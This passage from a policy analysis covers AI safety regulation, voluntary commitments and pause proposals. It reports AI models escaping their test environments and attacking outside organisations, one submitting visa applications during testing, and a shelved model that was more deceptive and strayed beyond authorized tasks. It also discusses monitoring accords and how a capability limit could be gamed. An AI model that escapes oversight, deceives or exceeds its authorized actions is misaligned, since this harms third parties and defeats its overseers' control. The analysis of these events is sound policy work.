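Reformers answer the broader objection by pointing to what happens after an incident becomes public. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and Anthropic then disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the European Commission asked both companies for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations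 could begin in December or January, though the Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, and both companies were still testing when the breaches happened. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, Europe's strongest rules will not apply to some of the most dangerous work until a company releases the result.

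California acted on the same information. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety.

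Public nuisance and deception were grounds for a lawsuit long before SB 53, and Bonta's capacity to act does not obviously come from that law either. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was building an AI accountability programme while investigating sexual images made by another company's chatbot.

These cases are good evidence that information leads to enforcement, but weaker evidence that disclosure laws supply the information. SB 53 did not compel OpenAI to report the attack. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. OpenAI might therefore have found it hard to stay silent whatever the law required.

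Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI decide what outsiders could examine. The company gave access to two research non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, but limited them to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. A law requiring audits could have prevented OpenAI from setting these limits. The EU's rules already helped in one respect by giving the Commission an enforcement power to back up its questions.

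### What reformers want next

The main reform groups do not consider SB 53 sufficient. Encode accepted it as a compromise, but its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, later told Mission Local that if the stronger SB 1047 had become law, California could have started setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent incidents like OpenAI's. ARI's federal plan also goes well beyond disclosure.

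In November 2026 Newsom's office published recommendations that come much closer to these aims. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

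Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said the recommendations took the challenge seriously. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of responses, he singled out the proposals for mandatory minimum standards and for evaluators to work inside the companies, and welcomed the plan to correct the scope of existing state laws. His reasons suggest that he sees a disclosure law as something to build on.

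On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills based on the recommendations. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on both, describes AB 1 as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. That bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and allow emergency shutdowns. SB 27 would go further. It would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research, make them wait before using a new model for that research and allow the state to limit how fast AI's abilities advance.

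Encode is co-sponsoring both bills. Its president, Sneha Revanur, called passing them "a Herculean political feat", but said "we need to do whatever it takes to get serious laws in time". So a group that favors incremental reform is now asking for direct limits on development, although neither bill would ban superintelligence outright.

AB 1 is the best example so far of the ratchet that Levin described, because it would amend SB 53 and add to powers the state already has. SB 53 gave legislators a text to amend, but they wanted a stronger law so soon because of rogue AI incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that alarm over these incidents prompted the September order that led to the recommendations, and that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed. Mowshowitz, who supports both new bills, likewise thinks SB 27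 would have been well outside the Overton window a year earlier and that events changed this.

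## Voluntary commitments and conditional pauses

Voluntary commitments can serve as a model for later laws. The safety frameworks that SB 53 made compulsory, for example, began as voluntary commitments. A company can make such a commitment in weeks, without a vote in any legislature, and can apply it to its work in every country. By contrast, New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it does not take effect until January 2027.

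Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a voluntary commitment that laws later copied. Anthropic published it in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union then began to require such documents. Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped inform these rules. The company has an interest in saying so, but California's SB 53 does require much the same kind of document from large developers.

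The weakness of voluntary commitments is that a company can sign one and then do little. The public may also believe the company has taken serious action when nothing has changed. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on the promises companies made to the Biden administration.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments remained in place after the change of president, although Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

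Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the commitments' own wording. They gave a company a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

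The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

Companies did best where keeping the promise also helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and only they had tested their models for every type of risk on the list. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its company scores.)

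These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its model weights well and have good reason not to explain how. Other scores are probably too generous. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they did not make models that produce any. Meta got a point for protecting children because it had a partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise.

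Wang and colleagues blame much of the poor record on how the White House designed the commitments. Many were vague, some did not suit the companies that signed them, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. They recommend that companies publish evidence of what they have done, such as a report six months after signing.

### The Seoul pledge and company frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This was a conditional pause, meaning a promise to stop if a stated condition is met.

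Each company set its own thresholds, however, and the pledge gave no deadline for reporting on individual models. TIME reported in August 2025 that 60 UK lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the pledge appointed no one to settle such disputes.

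Anthropic's policy has the best-documented history of any framework. The original version set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. In its original statement, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind.

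Anthropic kept an important part of this promise in May 2025, when it activated its third level of safeguards, which included filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content. It says it was often uncertain whether a model had crossed a threshold and applied the safeguards as a precaution.

It has also changed the policy many times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes these revisions:

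| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate independently leads to further tests, and no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one |
| May 2025 | The third level's security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
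| February 2026 | A complete rewrite separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | The threshold for automated research does not count as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI makes it much faster than it would otherwise be |

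Some of these changes have reasonable explanations. Anthropic excluded insiders because it thought attackers were more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and the April change gave outsiders more power. But Anthropic still decides when to change its own commitments. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

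*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the February 2026 rewrite the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now says it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

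Anthropic also gave the practical reason that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards it had envisaged for more dangerous models. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

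Many outsiders saw Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if rivals made no similar commitments, but one critic said its employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding. Anthropic was open about what it was giving up, which is better than quietly ignoring a rule, but it gave up the commitment before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep.

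OpenAI had already amended its own framework in April 2025 to let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company's framework allows this, one such release could give all of them a reason to relax their standards.

The new Anthropic policy does add ways for outsiders to judge the company. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and in certain circumstances independent experts must review the report with few or no redactions. A third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures have made its models safe. Anthropic will grade itself on the public goals in its safety roadmap, but it does not treat them as binding.

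### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. The accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had got beyond their test environments.

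*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to get into other computer systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should then receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

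The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

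The accord's dates and outside auditors address two of the faults in the 2023 commitments, since anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to judge the quality of the audit. The accord sets no deadline for finishing audits, and auditors may start a month before a company has standards to check. If each company writes its own standards, a strict company could fail its audit while a lax one passes. The auditors also report to the company's directors, whereas Wang and colleagues want the public to be able to verify that companies have kept their promises.

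The accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The pledges are still voluntary, but his task force took a firmer tone in October, when it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

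The government has some indirect leverage. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead the task force. The commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that announced an audit but never arranged one might face a claim. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would be harder to sue because it would not have deceived anyone.

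The task force at least acted quickly, taking its first action within two weeks of the signing. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that the action followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. By contrast, California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

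The signatories disagree with the administration about whether the accord is enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law but does not commit anyone to doing so.

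### The 2023 dispute over conditional pauses

Unlike the accord, safety frameworks included commitments to stop under certain conditions, at least on paper. In 2023, advocates disagreed about whether this made the frameworks a good kind of pause or an excuse to avoid one. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right". An open-ended demand to stop leaves unclear what would allow work to resume. A framework could specify which abilities would trigger a pause and which safeguards would end it, and governments could later make those conditions compulsory. Leahy and Alfour, who supported an immediate halt, thought companies were using the policies to make a moratorium look extreme.

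Later events partly support both views. Governments adopted the idea of published frameworks, as Hubinger's side had hoped. But the California and New York laws did not include a duty to pause, and Anthropic then dropped its own unconditional commitment to do so.

A conditional pause also works only if people can tell when the condition has been met, which proved difficult for Anthropic. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

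The current policy keeps a narrower conditional pause for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI research done by AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is level with it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but a firm promise would matter most in a close race against a careless rival.

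### Why a conditional pledge costs less

Stop the AI Race, a protest campaign, makes the simpler demand that the head of each leading company pledge to pause if all the others do. This is a much smaller commitment than pausing alone, because no company would have to pause while another leading company continued.

Suppose each company assigns a value of 5 to continuing while its rival stops and 3 to a pause by both, which would make both safer. It assigns 2 to a race between them and 0 to stopping while its rival continues. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for the basic argument.

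| Company A's policy | If B stops | If B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Continue whatever B does | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| Stop whatever B does | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Stop only if B stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If A stops unconditionally, B does better by continuing, and A gets 0. If A always continues, B will continue too, and both get 2. If A pledges to stop only if B does, B does better by stopping, since it gets 3 rather than 2. If B continues anyway, A still gets 2, the same as without the pledge.

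This works only if A can see what B is doing. B could announce a pause and secretly keep training, which would give it 5 and leave A with 0. If A thinks there is a 20% chance of this, a joint pause is worth 80% of 3, or 2.4, which is still better than racing. A should refuse if the chance is above one in three. At 40%, for example, a joint pause is worth only 1.8.

Inspection also has to deter B. Suppose A resumes work as soon as it catches B cheating, so B gets 2 instead of 5. With a 50% chance of being caught, B can expect 3.5 from cheating, more than the 3 it gets from an honest pause. Inspectors would need to catch cheating more than two-thirds of the time to make honesty the better choice. Outside auditors who could see how a company used its computers might manage this within one country, but checking rivals abroad is much harder.

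Agreement becomes harder as the number of companies grows. If each of a company's four rivals is 80% likely to join, independently of the others, the chance that all four join is 41%. The campaigners therefore have to decide who counts as "all the others", since a broad definition lets any small developer block the pause and a narrow one leaves out companies that could catch up.

A pledge that is easy to make is also weak evidence that a company means it. An executive who is sure that a rival will refuse can promise to pause without expecting to have to. The example also assumes that both companies prefer a joint pause to a race, but an executive who expects to win or thinks the danger is small might not. Even so, a public refusal would be informative to campaigners, because the company could no longer blame its rivals for its own decision to continue.

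### The proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something close to a series of conditional pauses. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, adjust those limits over time, and have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported that month in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

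A shared limit has an advantage over Anthropic's policy because it would also restrain careless rivals. It also has an advantage over the Stop the AI Race pledge, since companies could keep working below the limit and would know what they had to do to go further. But the companies would need a measure of AI ability that everyone could check.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is about 10, and if that improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to about 5. Models with lower perplexity have generally learned more from their training text, and calculating it does not require anyone to judge whether an answer is good.

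Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with other companies, but argued that perplexity does not capture much of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expected a limit on perplexity to lead companies to do more of this training.

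He also thought the measure would be easy to game. A company might, for example, train a model to predict the test passages badly without weakening its other abilities. The limit would then hold back honest companies more than dishonest ones.

Kaplan objected to the measure but did not reject the idea of limits. Anthropic published figures that other companies can compare with their own, which is a modest start on verification. A better agreement would probably combine several tests of ability with inspection of how companies train their models. It might also need an exemption from competition law.

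### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a company's own standards can restrain it. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

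No law is known to have required this decision. OpenAI gave up, at least for a time, the income from a finished product in a very competitive market. That is more persuasive than a high score for publishing documents, because the standard changed what the company did even though the change cost it money.

However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure. California had subpoenaed it that month, and Florida had gone to court to restrict its work on new models. The day after the Reuters report, according to Basu, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI enforced its standards in one case but apparently disregarded warnings in the other.

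OpenAI also ran the tests and decided what counted as a failure, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the standard was or whether earlier models would have met it. Shelving a model keeps it from customers but does not necessarily stop the company from using it internally or training a successor. The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents happened during internal testing, so a decision about release would not have prevented it. The interruption was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

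## Which demands have become law, and why

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose how they manage risks, while no legislature has banned superintelligence. Incremental reformers can fairly claim more success, but California's governor vetoed their first major bill, and Congress has passed neither side's plans for frontier AI. Some drastic demands have succeeded locally, with dozens of towns and counties voting to ban or restrict data centres.

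### Two safety bills in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. Wiener called SB 1047 "a light touch, basic safety bill" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The state Senate passed that bill 32–1 in May 2024.

The bill was stricter than Wiener's description suggests. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". It would also have required them to undergo yearly audits and to certify their compliance to a new state division under penalty of perjury. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Encode, a co-sponsor, considered the bill very reasonable and had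 not expected such a large campaign against it.

Legislators then removed the new division and the perjury penalty, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 and the Senate approved it 30–9, but SB 1047 failed because the governor vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not overridden a governor for more than four decades.

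SB 53 left out most of what would have let the state interfere with a model.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | The developer decides, under its own published framework |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
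| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model | $1 million |
| New oversight body | A Board of Frontier Models | None |

If the computing for a model had cost $500 million, the fine under SB 1047 could have reached $50 million.

Newsom explained his veto differently in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when the model wasn't being used for anything risky. But SB 53, which he signed, also selects models by the computing power used to train them, so much of this objection applies to it too. SB 53's weaker duties probably mattered more than he acknowledged.

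Other things had changed by 2025, and any of these changes might have helped a stronger bill too. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report recommended more disclosure, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow it. Anthropic fully endorsed SB 53. Trump had also revoked Biden's order on AI, so California could no longer assume that companies were reporting to the federal government.

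### Whether SB 1047 was too strong or too mild

After SB 1047 was vetoed, a friend of MIRI's Nate Soares who had helped draft the bill thought a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares thought its supporters had asked for too little. During the drafting, he had advised them to be much more explicit about the danger of extinction and the need for strict rules. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he cites two Republicans' economic objections to AI regulation as evidence that politicians had not understood that the bill was about extinction. Senator Ted Cruz thought regulation would put the US behind China, and J.D. Vance thought it would protect established companies from new competitors.

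SB 53 gives the drafter's view some support, since Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same senator. His veto message is also some evidence against Soares's view, because he rejected SB 1047 even though he accepted that the danger was serious and agreed that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he did not mention extinction, and a governor who expected AI to kill everyone might have cared less about which models the bill covered.

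The veto of SB 1047 does not show which view is right, because nobody introduced the blunt bill that Soares wanted. Under either view, a bill like SB 1047 could fail, and the two differ only on how a blunter bill would have fared. Soares concedes this, noting that he and his friend each saw the veto as confirming what they already believed. His friend was later surprised by how many prominent people endorsed Soares's book, but pointed out that a blunt message could work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

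A better test would compare similar states that considered a blunt bill and a mild one in the same year. Even that comparison would show only which bill was easier to pass. Soares also doubts that mild bills do enough, and their passage is not evidence that they do.

### Two bills on children's chatbots

Newsom's decisions on chatbots for children are easier to compare, because he vetoed one bill and signed another on the same day, 13 October 2025. Both bills concerned companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and followed reports of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

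AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. Newsom said he shared her aim, but feared that the bill's broad restrictions could amount to a total ban on children using such products. His fear was reasonable, since no developer can be sure that a chatbot will never say something harmful.

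SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, lets companies keep offering chatbots to children if they take precautions. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide, remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take steps to keep sexual material away from them. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits and a ban on unpredictable rewards, which can keep users coming back. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, withdrew its support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it.

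SB 243 is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. Newsom was therefore willing to sign a law that exposed companies to private lawsuits. Both bills he vetoed could have kept a product off the market, which the bills he signed could not easily do.

This pattern comes from only four decisions by one governor, and he has since changed his position. In November 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their developers' tests, his office published recommendations that include minimum standards and emergency shutdowns.

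### The prospects of the ban bills

The Sanders–Casar bill, which would keep far more than a chatbot off the market, started with little support in Congress. It had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Even if all of the roughly 100 members of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which Casar chairs, voted for the bill, it would need more than 100 other votes to pass the House. Ro Khanna, a prominent progressive, responded to the announcement with a much smaller demand, an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

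Democrats then won both the House and the Senate in November, as Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. From January they will chair the committees that decide which bills get hearings, but bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. They would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and two-thirds of both houses if Trump vetoed the bill. The day before the sponsors unveiled the bill, he told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A federal ban before 2029 would therefore need either his consent or many Republican votes.

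Sobel's bill faces a simpler obstacle, the British government's opposition. MLex notes that private members' bills without government support rarely become law, and that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Parliament sets aside little time for such bills, so opponents can usually defeat them by delaying them. There are exceptions, such as the 1967 act that legalised abortion, but the government of the day gave that bill extra time for debate.

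In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepted that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but argued that it would force the government to confront the threat. He also urged the House of Lords to take up his "kill switch" proposal, a power to shut down dangerous AI that he had proposed as an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. This route is more promising because the government already wants the cybersecurity bill to pass, but it is also incremental.

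### What ControlAI's signatures show

ControlAI's strongest evidence that a ban can succeed is its list of parliamentary supporters, which grew from 112 in early 2026 to more than 125 by the summer. That is impressive for a small non-profit, but it is fewer than one in ten members of the two Houses.

Not all of these supporters have endorsed a ban. According to Sobel, they recognised superintelligence as a threat to global and national security, and supported ControlAI's call for "binding regulations on the most powerful AI". An MP who wanted only a licensing system could agree to that. When campaigners asked for more, just over 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister in support of Sobel's ban. Even if all of them came from the original list, more than 40% of the supporters on that list did not sign the letter, although some may have missed it.

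Voting for a ban would be harder than signing a statement, which carries little risk for an MP and has no effect on any company. An MP from the governing party who voted for a ban against the government's instructions might lose the chance of a ministerial job, and would have to defend the details of a law that could send an engineer to prison for life.

The signatures are better evidence for Gabriel Alfour's more modest claim that many legislators will take extinction seriously once somebody explains it to them. They also gave ControlAI a group of signatories it could ask to do something more difficult. One signatory, Sobel, later introduced ControlAI's bill.

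### What the public wants

Supporters of a ban also point to polls, especially FLI's autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults. In that survey, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe, and Hardin reports that 73% wanted robust regulation.

The 64% combines people who thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proved safe with people who thought it should never be developed. Only the second group clearly wants a permanent ban. The first might be satisfied with a regulator that approved a model only after its developer had shown it was safe, so the result supports strict licensing at least as well as prohibition. FLI commissioned the poll to accompany its own campaign.

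Polls by organisations without such a campaign also find that Americans are wary of AI, but they rarely ask about a ban. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed about 3,100 US adults and found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In a later NBC survey, 26% of respondents had a positive impression of AI and 46% had a negative one, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Someone with a negative impression could support a ban, a tax or no new policy.

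People can also agree with a policy without caring enough about it to change their vote. Suppose 64,000 of a district's 100,000 voters oppose superintelligence, but only 500 would abandon a candidate over it. The candidate could ignore the majority and lose only those 500 votes, which may be safer than supporting a ban if that would provoke a well-funded opponent.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two subjects, so it counted people worried about extinction along with people worried about their electricity bills. Voters could also name any number of other issues as major factors. The poll is good evidence that politicians can no longer treat AI as a specialist subject, but weak evidence that voters will reward them for supporting a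 ban on superintelligence.

### Industry money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors have spent money on elections to try to deter politicians from supporting regulation. Their largest network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns) is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the largest donors.

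Supporters of stronger rules also had funding. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. By Gage's count, super PACs that favoured light regulation spent $27.9 million on the midterms, while those that favoured stronger rules or campaigned against the AI industry's influence spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a higher total of $79 million from a different tracker.

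The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may not deter other politicians from sponsoring safety laws.

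In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. In one, for a Senate seat in South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat a Republican she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline". The network also backed many winners, but mostly in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't*, explains how this tactic makes a group's record look better than it is. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that also uses it, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

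Party seems to have mattered more than AI in these defeats. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who will enter Congress, while most of its Republicans lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that Public First spent $960,000 helping an Alabama Republican through a primary, but he lost in November.

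The results weaken the industry's ability to frighten legislators. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the results did not test support for a ban, because Public First campaigned for safeguards. Anthropic is unlikely to fund a campaign to outlaw its own most advanced work, so incremental reformers have a wealthy ally that supporters of a ban lack. This helps explain why the reformers' bills get further, but it also gives one company influence over which reforms receive money.

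Neither a company's support nor a modest demand guarantees that a bill will become law. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the White House pressed Utah legislator Doug Fiefia to drop a bill that only required transparency. He responded by campaigning against AI super PACs and plans to keep working on AI policy in the state Senate.

### Bans that have passed

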